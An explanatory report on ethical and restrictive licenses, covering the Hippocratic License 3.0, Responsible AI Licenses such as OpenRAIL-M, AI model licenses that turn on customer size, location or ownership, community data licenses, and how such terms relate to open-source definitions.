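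The license makes its ethical standards conditions of the grant, so breaking them can be copyright infringement as well as breach of contract. It also keeps the severability rule from version 2.1 but drops the sentence that let a court modify the terms. Under this rule, if a court finds the ethical standards unenforceable, the licensee loses all rights under the license. The Organization for Ethical Source's FAQ describes the rule differently, saying that a court would strike the unenforceable clause and "the remainder of the license remains intact".

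Version 3.0 largely answers Mitchell's main complaint, because its base text sets out the rules and cites the declarations only for context. It also makes clear when a license ends. It is weaker than 2.1 on who decides whether a licensee has complied. It removes the arbitrator, so until a court rules, the licensor and the licensee can each insist on their own view. The 30-day period starts with a notice, but the text does not specify who may send one or what evidence it needs.

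### Modules, including seats on the board

Developers can add modules, which are extra clauses on particular causes, through a "license builder" on the license's website. The full text contains 16 modules. Haque wanted to let maintainers support causes that mattered to them without putting every cause into the base license.

Many of the modules exclude certain kinds of organizations. One covers businesses that extract or sell fossil fuels or minerals, and another covers entities that conduct military activities. The law enforcement module excludes anyone who provides goods or services to a police agency. Read literally, this includes a bakery that supplies a police station. Three modules refer to lists that other people maintain: the Carbon Underground 200, the boycott targets of the Boycott, Divestment and Sanctions movement, and U.S. customs orders about forced labor. This brings back a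 problem that Mitchell found in 2.0, because someone other than the licensor can change who qualifies after the software is released.

The "bod" module applies "if the Licensee has a Board of Directors". It requires the licensee to ensure that "30% of Licensee's board seats" belong to "Workers paid no more than 200% of the compensation" of its lowest-paid worker. If a company has a ten-member board and its lowest-paid worker earns $25,000 a year, three board members would have to be workers who earn no more than $50,000.

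This is an organizational condition, but it is less demanding than those in the cooperative licenses, since outside shareholders can own the whole company and fill the other seven seats. The results for the organizations in the earlier scheduling example would also differ. A worker cooperative with fairly equal pay would pass easily. A freelancer has no board, so the module would not apply. A nonprofit hospital with twelve volunteer directors would fail until it gave four seats to lower-paid staff, although the Anti-Capitalist license lets it use the software regardless of who sits on its board.

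The wording leaves several things open:

- It does not specify whether "compensation" is hourly or yearly. The license counts part-time and temporary staff as workers, so a cleaner who earns $9,000 a year for a few hours a week could lower the limit to $18,000. Few full-time employees could then qualify for a seat.
- It does not require an election. Management could appoint three loyal employees, and the other workers would have no say in who represented them.
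- It asks for "30%", not "at least 30%". A board of seven cannot have exactly 30% of anything, so the sensible reading is a minimum, which here means three seats.

A company that received a notice would have only 30 days to change its board, which often requires a shareholders' meeting. Outsiders can usually look up directors' names, but they rarely know what the lowest-paid worker earns. No one has published a count of the projects that have added the module. The license that wesinator quoted included it along with eight other modules.

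### What its authors think it can do

The Organization for Ethical Source believes that the Hippocratic License is enforceable but "cannot say with absolute certainty" until a court has tested it. It admits that some clauses are "more experimental than others" and that the license does not meet the Open Source Definition. The Corporate Accountability Lab offers free advice to developers who use the license but does not take cases to court, so a volunteer developer who wanted to sue would have to find and pay another lawyer.

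*The Hippocratic License*, an unfinished preview of the license's website, acknowledges that when a state itself violates human rights, a license "is likely to be unenforceable" and legal remedies have little chance of deterring the state. The aim is instead to "cause friction" for companies that help, such as Palantir, which used open-source software in its work for ICE. A license could make the contractor's work more expensive, though it could not prevent abuses at the border.

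When an existing project switches to the Hippocratic License, a contractor can avoid the new terms by continuing to use the last release under the old license. The organization acknowledges that new terms do not bind people who received the code under earlier ones.

Some supporters also value what the license lets developers say to their employers. Mike Nolan, who joined the working group on version 3.0 as a skeptic, came to see the license as "a symbol and tool for workers" who want guarantees about how others use what they build.

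### Adoption

There is no reliable count of projects under the license. The *Hippocratic License 2.1* page on the package index Libraries.io lists 195 packages, including 114 for JavaScript and 59 for Ruby. The page is undated, though its contents suggest late 2024, and it covers only one version of the license and only software published as packages. For comparison, *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) covers 131 million projects. About 17% had a license, and 65% of those used MIT, or more than 14 million projects.

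A few of the 195 packages are very popular. React-leaflet, which puts interactive maps on web pages, uses version 2.1 of the license. Snyk's *react-leaflet vulnerabilities* reports 892,100 downloads a week. VCR, a Ruby tool that records a program's web requests and replays them in tests, has had over 153 million downloads, according to RubyGems' *vcr 6.3.0* (2024). That total includes releases from before the license change, and automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

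Downloads also do not show that users accepted the terms. SonarSource's *evaluating an ethical license for corporate use* warned that companies unaware of VCR's change might be violating the license. RubyGems lists VCR under both "Hippocratic-2.1" and "MIT". If users may choose either, those who choose MIT are not bound by the ethical terms. Animate.css, a library of web animations, adopted the license only for the newest code in its repository. A user pointed out in *The license on NPM is still listed as MIT* that the packaged release still had the old license, and a maintainer replied that people should feel free to use that release.

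The best-known adopters use version 2.1, which imposes no duty of care toward supply chains and no rule about boards on their users. At least one package on NuGet, a catalog for Microsoft's .NET platform, carries the text of 3.0. Adoption of 3.0 is harder to measure because the Organization for Ethical Source has registered 2.1 in the SPDX catalog but not yet 3.0, so automated counts can easily miss projects that use the newer version.

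The organization planned to design more modules but may lack the money. Gehl (2026), who recommends its work, wrote in November 2026 that the project was "out of funding", though others could still revive it. The organization's Mastodon profile still describes it as the steward of the license.

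## How do Responsible AI Licenses restrict use?

Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) forbid particular uses of the licensed work, whereas version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License sets conditions on the licensee's general conduct. A company that mistreats its staff can therefore keep using a model under a RAIL as long as it avoids the uses the license lists. These restrictions are also meant to apply when the model is passed on to others and to new models that other people build from it.

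### What a RAIL covers

The RAIL Initiative set two requirements for calling a license a Responsible AI License (RAIL). The license must restrict what licensees do with the work, and anyone who passes the work on or builds on it must include at least the same restrictions. Letters in the license's name show what it restricts: D for data, A for an application or hosted service, M for a model's weights and S for source code. A RAIL-MS would cover a model and its code. AI projects often release these components under different terms. For example, BLOOM, an openly released language model from 2022, had restrictions on its weights but not on its code, which its developers had obtained under an open-source license.

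In an OpenRAIL, "Open" means that the licensee pays nothing and can modify, share or sell the work under terms it chooses, as long as it passes on the restrictions. A plain RAIL can charge a fee or forbid redistribution. The names are not fully reliable, since one license for academic papers is labeled "Open" but, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, allows only research use. The label also does not mean that a license is open source. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, the question-and-answer page for a license on code-writing models, says that the license does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, and the Free Software Foundation rejects such licenses as nonfree.

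In their original proposal, Contractor and colleagues showed two ways to write the restrictions. They turned principles from the Montreal Declaration, a statement on AI ethics, into clauses, such as a duty to tell people when an AI system affected a decision about them. They also wrote clauses to address the known weaknesses of five IBM models. For example, the clause for a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States banned using it to forecast anywhere else. They did not test whether licensees would obey the clauses. The sample license also contains a drafting error in its penalties, which let the licensor post a notice that the license "was violated by the Licensor" instead of the licensee.

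### The list of forbidden uses

BigScience (2022), the research collaboration that created BLOOM, wrote the most influential Responsible AI License, the Open RAIL-M License of August 18, 2022. Its Attachment A forbids 13 uses. The first is any use that breaks an applicable law, and several others, such as exploiting minors, are already illegal in most places.

Some of the other restrictions go well beyond the law. Nobody may use the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results, not even a hospital whose doctors check every answer. Nobody may use it to produce information for law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes. Users may not publish its output without saying that a machine generated it. They may not use it to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", so a theater critic who used the model to polish a harsh review might be in breach. The restrictions on discrimination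 cover uses that have a discriminatory effect, even if the user did not intend it.

Later drafters edited the list for their own models. The version for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, drops two restrictions, according to the RAIL Initiative's RAIL FAQ. In BigScience's text, these are the duty to label machine-made content and the ban on impersonating people, which explicitly mentions deepfakes. A deepfake made to harass somebody would still break the Stable Diffusion license. BigCode added a ban on malware and removed BigScience's requirement that users make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model.

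### One restriction from base model to application

Suppose a software company downloads a base model under BigScience's license and fine-tunes it (trains it further) to answer shoppers' questions. It supplies the result to a pharmacy chain, which puts it on its website as a chatbot. The license's ban on medical advice passes with the model from the software company to the pharmacy chain.

1. The company receives the weights together with OpenRAIL-M, and that license binds it directly. It may fine-tune the model and charge for the result, but it may not run a symptom checker.
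2. The fine-tuned model is a derivative. The company can supply it under an ordinary commercial contract, but paragraph 4(a) requires that contract to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision". The company must also hand over a copy of OpenRAIL-M. The contract binds the pharmacy.
3. The pharmacy's customers never receive a copy of the model, but the license treats hosting as distribution. The website's terms of use must therefore repeat the restrictions, and those terms bind the customers.
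4. A customer asks whether a painkiller is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets, and the chatbot answers. The pharmacy has now given medical advice and broken its contract with the company. The customer has only received advice, which the list does not forbid. A customer who manages a care home and passes the answer on to a resident may have broken the website's terms.

The restrictions still apply if the company doesn't reuse the base model's weights but uses its answers to train a new model to perform similarly. The license counts that new model as a derivative too.

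If the company's contract omits the restrictions, the company has broken OpenRAIL-M, but the contract does not prohibit the pharmacy from giving medical advice. BigScience could argue that OpenRAIL-M binds the pharmacy anyway, because it defines the licensee to include anyone "making use of the Model". Mitchell (2023) raised the same problem in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, with the example of a user who harasses someone through another company's version of a model. Mitchell could not tell from the license's text whether the victim or BigScience could sue, or whether that company had to act.

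BigCode's later version of the license settles part of this by making compliance "a condition to the grants" of permission, as version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License does. The original developer may then have a copyright claim even against a user it has no contract with. BigCode's version also lets people who share the model replace the original wording with similar use conditions, which makes the conditions easier to fit into an existing contract but harder to check. The lawyer Kate Downing and the scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley have questioned whether courts would enforce such terms.

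BigScience also reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely, but it cannot do this when the weights are on someone else's computer, because they contain no mechanism for it. BigCode acknowledges the same about its own models.

### How many models carry these restrictions

McDuff and colleagues counted licenses on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In September 2022, 209 model repositories had a RAIL, about 1% of those with any license. The number rose to 4,035 (10%) in January 2023 and 41,700 (24%) in January 2024, when only the Apache license was more common, at 38%. RAILs ranked fourth by downloads, behind the Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses.

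Text-to-image models made up the largest group under RAILs, because of Stable Diffusion. The flow-down clause probably explains much of this growth. Anyone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and shares the result must pass on the restrictions, and the easiest way is to reuse the license. The count of 41,700 repositories is therefore higher than the number of separate decisions to restrict use.

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, covered 1,704,180 models in 2025, of which almost 650,000 had a license. It put RAILs at 12.1% and open-source licenses at 61.5%. These must be shares of the licensed models, since 61.5% of all 1.7 million would exceed the number with any license. The 12.1% under RAILs comes to about 79,000 models with use restrictions.

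The 2025 study counted every license with use restrictions as a RAIL, including Meta's Llama license, which the earlier study counted separately. Adding the 3,566 Llama 2 repositories to the January 2024 figure gives a share of 26%. So the number of restricted models seems to have grown while their share roughly halved, but the comparison is rough because the studies used different categories.

The most recent count, from about April 2026, is RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face*. RedMonk, a software industry analysis firm, scanned about 2.9 million models and found that almost 70% had no license. Among the licensed models, Apache was about two and a half times as common as MIT, and the OpenRAIL family came third. More than two thirds had a license that the Open Source Initiative approves.

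An unlicensed model may still be subject to restrictions. If its uploader made it from a model under OpenRAIL-M, they had a duty to pass on the restrictions, whether or not they knew. A permissive label can also be wrong. RedMonk points to models labeled Apache whose developers trained them using Llama and had no right to offer them on those terms. Audits have looked for missing license terms more systematically.

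### OpenRAIL-M compared with Llama and Gemma

Meta and Google restricted the use of their open-weight language models, Llama and Gemma, without calling the terms a RAIL. Their restrictions overlap with those in RAILs, and the bans on harassment are a typical example. BigScience's ban is seven words long. Meta's policy forbids users to "engage in, promote, incite, or facilitate" harassment, and Google's covers content that helps people bully or intimidate others. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* measured how many two-word sequences the use clauses of such licenses share, and found that most overlapped with at least one other license by 10% or more.

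McDuff and colleagues compared seven licenses and sorted their 77 clauses into 22 groups. Nearly all the licenses covered discrimination, disinformation and illegal acts, but only some covered medicine or the military. One of the seven, Meta's terms for Llama 2, restricted military uses and also required developers to tell end users about known dangers. BigScience's list includes neither provision.

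Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* closely follow the structure of BigScience's license. They define derivatives in almost the same way, including models trained on Gemma's output, and require anyone who shares Gemma to make the restrictions an enforceable part of any agreement. If the pharmacy's chatbot had come from an early Gemma model, the same documents would have bound the same people. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* takes a simpler approach, in which the licensee agrees not to "use, or allow others to use" the model for the forbidden purposes.

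OpenRAIL-M is more stable for the licensee. Its list of prohibited uses is part of the license, whereas Gemma's is in a separate document, the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which Google can update "from time to time". A company could build a lawful product on Gemma, and Google could later prohibit it. Google can also end the agreement after any breach, and the user must then delete every copy. BigScience's copyright license is "irrevocable", though subject to its terms, and has no comparable clause.

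### Developers that dropped the restrictions

The Llama and Gemma restrictions now apply mainly to older models. Google released Gemma 4 on April 2, 2026 under the Apache license, which contains no list of forbidden uses. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) explains that developers can now build without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". The earlier Gemma models, from which people had made more than 100,000 variants, stay under the old terms.

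Meta's Llama models also keep their license, but Meta has moved on to a family called Muse. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache in August. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called that "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Meta may not use Apache for every model. In October it released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, and Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026) describes that release as conditional.

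The Chinese company DeepSeek had made a similar change earlier, releasing its V3 model with use restrictions but its reasoning model R1 under the MIT license. As of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi were other prominent model families with open-source licenses that had no use restrictions, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*. Stable Diffusion is an exception, since it switched from a restricted license to an open-source one and then back. The study suggests that developers are unsure about clauses that nobody has standardized or tested in court.

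These changes reduce what a RAIL can prevent. OpenRAIL-M prohibits a contractor from using a model under that license to screen asylum seekers, but the contractor can use Gemma 4 or Muse Glimmer instead without breaking any license term, though the screening may still be illegal. OpenRAIL-M has more effect on a developer who has already built on a restricted model and would find switching expensive.

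There is still some demand for restrictions. PEReN, the French government's center of expertise on digital regulation, prefers very open models whose license "does not allow unethical usage". The engineering association IEEE has also published a standard for such licenses.

### Standard clauses or custom ones

McDuff and colleagues wanted developers to choose from a common set of clauses. Their strongest argument is that licensees otherwise cannot tell what a license permits. A developer who combines models under several RAILs will probably have to follow the strictest restrictions in each, and may need a lawyer to work out what those are. Standard wording also makes licenses easier to search and count. Drafting is also hard for licensors. The researchers interviewed four people who had released projects under RAILs, and one said licensing was "not our expertise".

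Four interviews with people who had already chosen a RAIL show why a single list of restrictions might not satisfy everyone, though they are little evidence about developers in general. A roboticist wanted to forbid the destruction of people or property, which lists written for language models did not cover. Translation errors that are harmless in a holiday app could be dangerous in a medical record, and legislation can hardly set a separate rule for each model.

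Custom terms can also match what a developer has trained its model to refuse. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) observes that the risks Meta tried to train out of Llama 2, including "unqualified advice" on medicine, law and finance, correspond closely to the model's use policy. BigScience's ban on medical advice makes no allowance for qualifications. Google has a separate policy for its health models, the *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, and a general ban on medical advice would make little sense for them.

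McDuff and colleagues implemented their compromise, "standardized customization", as a website that generates licenses. Every license includes 10 mandatory clauses, and the developer can add any of 15 others. Between March 2024 and May 2025, users created 308 licenses with the website, not counting obvious tests. About half of the users changed the selection of clauses. More than half of the licenses covered models, and nearly half covered source code, which earlier RAILs had mostly not covered. Research-only licenses were the most popular kind.

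Users rarely chose the clauses about death or bodily harm. The researchers suspect that people find it hard to imagine a text model injuring anyone. But the data cover only people who sought out a RAIL generator, and they created 308 licenses in 14 months, while Hugging Face has hundreds of thousands of licensed models.

Custom clauses that describe a model's weaknesses can become outdated, and the generator does not solve this problem. A RAIL must pass on at least the original restrictions, even after someone has fixed the weakness. If a French team retrained the weather model from the original proposal on French data, the license would still forbid using the new model to forecast the weather in France. A drafter could let such a clause lapse once a new version passes a specified test, but the license would then no longer fit the RAIL Initiative's definition. Bans on harassment or fraud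 do not become outdated in this way, so they are better suited to a list of restrictions that must apply to every later model.

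## Which AI licenses already depend on the customer's size, ownership or location?

While Google and Meta were dropping their lists of forbidden uses, other AI companies were adding conditions about the customer. These are ordinary commercial terms about how much the customer earns, how many users it has, where it is based and who owns it, and none of them favors cooperatives.

### Size

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires a company to get Meta's permission if its products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before Llama 4's release. Meta can refuse "in its sole discretion". The license for Llama 2, released in July 2023, had the same clause, and Fortune (2023) reported that it shut out Meta's largest rivals, possibly including TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

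Llama's license applies its limit of 700 million monthly users only once for each version. Llama 4 came out on April 5, 2025, so only a company's user count for March 2025 matters. A company with 650 million users that month can keep using Llama 4 after it reaches a billion, while one that had 720 million and then lost half of them still needs permission. The license does not explain how to count people who use more than one of a company's apps, so a company with two apps of 400 million users each could be above or below the limit. A company over the limit can still buy another firm's finished product that contains Llama, because the clause does not apply to an "integrated end user product".

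Mistral set a much lower limit for Devstral 2, a coding model that the French company released in December 2025. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) grants no rights if the "global consolidated monthly revenue of your company (or that of your employer)" exceeded $20 million in the previous month, a rate of $240 million a year. The test repeats every month, so a toy maker that takes in $12 million in most months and $35 million in December would lose its rights in January and regain them in February.

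The employer clause probably covers more people than Mistral intended. It excludes a bank clerk who runs Devstral 2 at home as a hobby, because the bank's revenue is far above the limit and the license makes no exception for private use or research. Revenue is also a poor measure of a company's resources. A start-up that has raised $500 million and sold nothing qualifies for the license, but a supermarket worker cooperative with annual sales of $300 million does not.

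Mistral wants large companies to pay for Devstral 2, either by requesting a commercial license or by using the model on Mistral's servers. The company set server prices of $0.40 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $2.00 per million output tokens, after a free period. Mistral released the smaller Devstral Small 2 under the Apache license, which has no revenue limit. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’* that the company planned another custom license for the much bigger Mistral Large 4.

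The Chinese company Moonshot AI began with a lighter requirement. Its license for Kimi K2, which Willison (2026) quotes in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, let any company use the model but required commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2".

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026 under a stricter license, included in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*. The license keeps the display rule and adds a condition for companies with a "Model as a Service" business, meaning that they let others use a language model and control its inputs or settings. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million "in total over any consecutive 12 months", the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Purely internal use and use through a Moonshot-certified partner are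 exempt.

The new condition combines size with line of business. An insurer with billions in revenue could use K3 in one feature of its customer app without an agreement, though it might have to display the model's name. A hosting company with $25 million in revenue that sells programmers access to models has to negotiate an agreement first. All of a group's revenue counts, so a retail group that runs a tiny hosting service would need an agreement even to use K3 in its shopping app. Because the phrase "any consecutive 12 months" has no end date, a company that exceeded the limit once might remain subject to the rule after it shrinks.

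The technology blog Interconnected called the $20 million limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The low limit gives Moonshot bargaining power. Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, without an agreement yet, and wanted as much as 30% of their revenue from K3 services. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to run it on their own computers. A condition that applies only to hosting companies would therefore still affect most customers' access to the model.

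### Location

Meta does not license Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the European Union or to companies with "a principal place of business" there. This term is in the use policy rather than the main license, and Microsoft repeats it in its model catalog entry *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. End users are exempt, so a Spanish shop can use an American company's product that contains Llama 4, but it cannot download the model and build its own product with it.

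The exclusion depends on where a company has its principal place of business, regardless of where its programmers work. An American company could let 300 engineers in Berlin work with the weights, while a French company could not use them in its Boston laboratory. The French company could, however, set up a British subsidiary with its own management in London. The subsidiary's principal place of business would then be outside the EU, and the exclusion does not mention ownership. It is unclear how the exclusion applies to a public university in the EU, which is neither an individual nor, in the usual sense, a company.

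In July 2026 Meta dropped the 700-million-user limit and the EU exclusion from its hosted service, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026), an entry in a database that tracks changes to companies' terms. A separate license covers the Llama 4 weights.

A government can also impose a condition based on nationality. In June 2026 Anthropic received a U.S. directive that barred all foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as CNA reported in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. It would have been hard to block only the people the order covered, because a provider usually knows a business customer's address but not the citizenship of each user.

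### Ownership

Anthropic does not offer its models in certain countries, including China and Russia. Its terms originally excluded customers by location, but Anthropic explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from those countries continued to get access through "subsidiaries incorporated in other countries". The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were being used this way. A rule based only on location treats such a subsidiary as a Singaporean customer.

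On September 4, 2025, Anthropic barred organizations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from places where it does not sell, wherever those organizations operate. The ban includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, even if the staff live abroad and would rather not. It also worried that these companies would train competing models on Claude's answers. According to The Decoder, the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

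The rule drew attention again in November 2026, when the policy changes Anthropic had announced in *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) took effect. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) that Anthropic would block Russian-controlled organizations, including those using Claude through cloud platforms. The independent outlet Meduza replied in *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) that the rule had existed since the previous year.

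### How to calculate 50%

Applying the figure to a group of companies takes some interpretation. Suppose a company headquartered in Shanghai owns 60% of A, a holding company in Singapore, and A owns 60% of B, a software company in Dublin. Unrelated investors own the rest of both A and B. Can B use Claude?

Multiplying the two 60% stakes gives the Shanghai company 36% of B, which is under the limit. This correctly measures its financial interest. If B paid a $1 million dividend and A passed on everything it received, the Shanghai company would get $360,000. But the Shanghai company can outvote all the other shareholders of A, and A can outvote all the other shareholders of B. Under ordinary voting rules, the Shanghai company can therefore choose B's directors, just as it could if it owned all of B.

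Anthropic's wording supports following the chain of control, which would exclude B, because the general rule is about control and ownership above 50% is only one case that it "includes". Multiplying the ownership percentages would also be easy to exploit. If a barred company owned 90% of the first company in a chain of seven, and each company owned 90% of the next, the barred company would control all seven but own less than 48% of the last one by multiplication.

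The rule is less clear when ownership is divided. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each own 30% of a customer, and a Canadian fund owns the other 40%. Together the Chinese companies own 60%, but neither has a majority. Anthropic's text refers to "companies" in the plural, and Anthropic's concern that a government could put pressure on owners applies to both. But nothing in the text requires adding up the stakes of separate owners, and two competitors that never vote together may not control the customer. The customer is probably barred, though it would have a better argument for access if one of the two companies were Russian, because no single government could direct both.

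The U.S. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions, answers these questions more explicitly. Under its 50 percent rule, sanctions on a person or company also apply to any entity in which sanctioned persons own at least half. OFAC (2014) confirmed that their stakes are added together, so the rule covers an entity in which two sanctioned persons own 25% each. For indirect ownership, if sanctioned persons own at least half of an intermediate company, OFAC counts that company's entire stake. If the Shanghai company were under sanctions, all of A's 60% stake in B would count, so the sanctions would also apply to B.

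The table compares Anthropic's rule, where the owner is a company headquartered in China, with the Treasury's, where the owner is a sanctioned person.

| Ownership of the customer | Anthropic's rule | Treasury's 50 percent rule |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has 60% of A, which has 60% of the customer | Barred | Covered |
| Two such owners have 30% each | Probably barred | Covered |
| The owner has exactly 50% | Barred only if the stake gives it control | Covered |
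| The owner has 40% and the right to appoint most directors | Barred | Not covered by the rule alone |
| The owner has 40% and no special rights | Not barred, unless it controls the customer in practice | Not covered |

Until recently, the Treasury deliberately kept its rule simple by basing it on ownership alone, so a company could apply it without judging who was really in charge. The law firm Davis Polk argues that guidance from March 31, 2026 has made the rule less clear. The guidance concerns sham transactions, in which a sanctioned person appears to give up property but keeps an interest in it. Under the guidance, companies should watch for transfers to relatives, needlessly complex structures, and former owners who stay involved, and should weigh all the circumstances. OFAC had already treated a U.S. trust as blocked because a sanctioned person could direct it, even though that person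 did not have a 50% stake.

Davis Polk objects that many of these warning signs have innocent explanations, since wealthy people often put assets in trust for their children. It also objects that OFAC does not explain how to clear a customer once a sign appears. Anthropic's control test can similarly leave customers uncertain. It can apply to a company that arranges its shares to stay at 49%, so a customer cannot be sure from a list of shareholders whether the test covers it.

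*Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes reports that Ant Group and ByteDance used overseas entities and cloud services to get around the ownership rule.

### Access by application

A provider that hosts its model can also vet each organization before granting access. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes two products built on the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic had released an earlier version, Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations so they could use it to secure their software.

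Here the provider judges the likely use by the kind of organization. A hospital's research laboratory might have a good reason to ask detailed questions about viruses, but the same hospital's billing department does not. The provider still has to decide which employees get access and monitor how they use it.

Developers can also vet people before giving them a model's weights. In February 2023, Meta took applications for its first LLaMA model from academic researchers, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories, and considered them case by case. Vetting controls only who gets the weights from the developer, because anyone who has them can copy them for somebody else.

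Vetting works less well when customers buy access through a reseller, because the provider may know only the reseller. OpenAI planned that, starting November 20, 2026, it would screen outside services that give users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

Programs for nonprofits need a simpler check. OpenAI's program, which began in 2024, uses an outside company, Goodstack, to confirm an applicant's nonprofit status. Anthropic started a similar program, Claude for Nonprofits, in December 2025. Both offer discounts, so mistakes matter less than they do for Mythos. A charity that is wrongly rejected can still pay the normal price, and a business that is wrongly accepted costs the provider some revenue.

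### Data licenses that favor particular communities

Some licenses for language data set terms by the user's location or identity to benefit the people who produced the data. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), from the Data Science Law Lab at the University of Pretoria, gives users in African and other developing countries broad free rights but requires users in richer countries to share the benefits. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab and colleagues, 2025) introduced another license with a collection of recorded speech in isiXhosa, a South African language. African organizations can use the data freely, while commercial users from elsewhere pay, and the money supports further data collection.

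Drafters of such licenses face the reverse of Anthropic's subsidiary problem. Many African start-ups register a parent company in Delaware because American investors prefer it. If eligibility depended only on the parent's address, a company with Nigerian founders and all its staff in Lagos would not qualify, but a Silicon Valley company's subsidiary in Lagos might. An ownership test would classify both correctly at first, but the Nigerian company could lose its eligibility if it later sold a majority of its shares to foreign investors, just when it had the money to use the data.

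Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, decides who may use its recordings under its Kaitiakitanga License, named after the Māori principle of guardianship. Users must respect Māori values and return any benefits to the Māori people. A foreign university could in principle qualify even if a New Zealand company did not. The license avoids defining a Māori organization by a percentage of its shares, but applicants cannot tell in advance whether they qualify.

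### What records can show

Legal form is the easiest of these attributes to check. Companies and charities normally appear in an official register, so a verification service can handle large numbers of nonprofits. A registered address is just as easy to find, but Llama 4's exclusion depends on the principal place of business, and a company with a registered address in Delaware may do all its work in Paris.

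Revenue is harder to check. Companies listed on a stock exchange publish audited accounts, but these cover a quarter or a year, and the Devstral license depends on the previous month's revenue. In Britain, a private company has nine months after the end of its financial year to file its accounts, and small companies can leave out their revenue. Mistral would therefore have to ask for internal figures. The 12-month period in Moonshot's license fits ordinary accounts better. User numbers usually come from the company itself, but Meta would hardly need a register to identify a company with close to 700 million users.

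Britain publishes the names of people who hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, while Delaware does not publish shareholders' names. A provider tracing ownership through a chain of companies needs records for each one, so a single company in a secretive jurisdiction can hide everyone behind it. Even a complete list of shareholders leaves out private agreements about how they will vote. Customers can supply ownership records and voting agreements, but the provider cannot easily tell whether any are missing.

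Identity checks on individuals do little to enforce Anthropic's rule, because a passport proves citizenship, while the rule depends on where a person is and who controls the company. A Chinese citizen in Munich may use Claude at a German-owned firm, but even a German citizen there may not use it for a Chinese-owned one. Since April 2026, Anthropic has asked some users for a government ID and a selfie, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). One user reported passing a review with a Chinese passport but later losing access, while others with Chinese passports kept their accounts. By November 12, Anthropic had not published the number of checks or closures.

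## Are these licenses open source, and can their code be combined with open-source code?

A license that excludes some organizations or forbids some purposes is not open source by the definitions most programmers use. The label has practical effects because Linux distributions and part of the European Union's AI Act rely on it. Combining restricted code with open-source code is a separate problem because the two licenses can have contradictory requirements.

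### What the definitions require

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GPL, calls a program free if its users have four freedoms. The first is the freedom to run the program as they wish, for any purpose. The others let users study and change it, share copies, and share modified versions.

In 1997 Debian, a volunteer-maintained version of the Linux operating system, adopted guidelines for which programs it could include. Bruce Perens, then the project's leader, drafted most of them. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), founded a year later, removed the references to Debian and adopted the result as the Open Source Definition. Criteria 5 and 6 are therefore the same in both documents. Criterion 5 forbids a license from discriminating against any person or group, and criterion 6 forbids it from restricting anyone's use of the program in a specific field of endeavor, such as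 business or genetic research.

According to the OSI's notes on the definition, criterion 5 is meant to let as many different people as possible contribute, and criterion 6 is mainly meant to stop licenses from shutting out commercial users. The notes also allow a license to warn people about export-control laws but not to make those laws license terms, so Hacktivismo's export ban would fail the definition.

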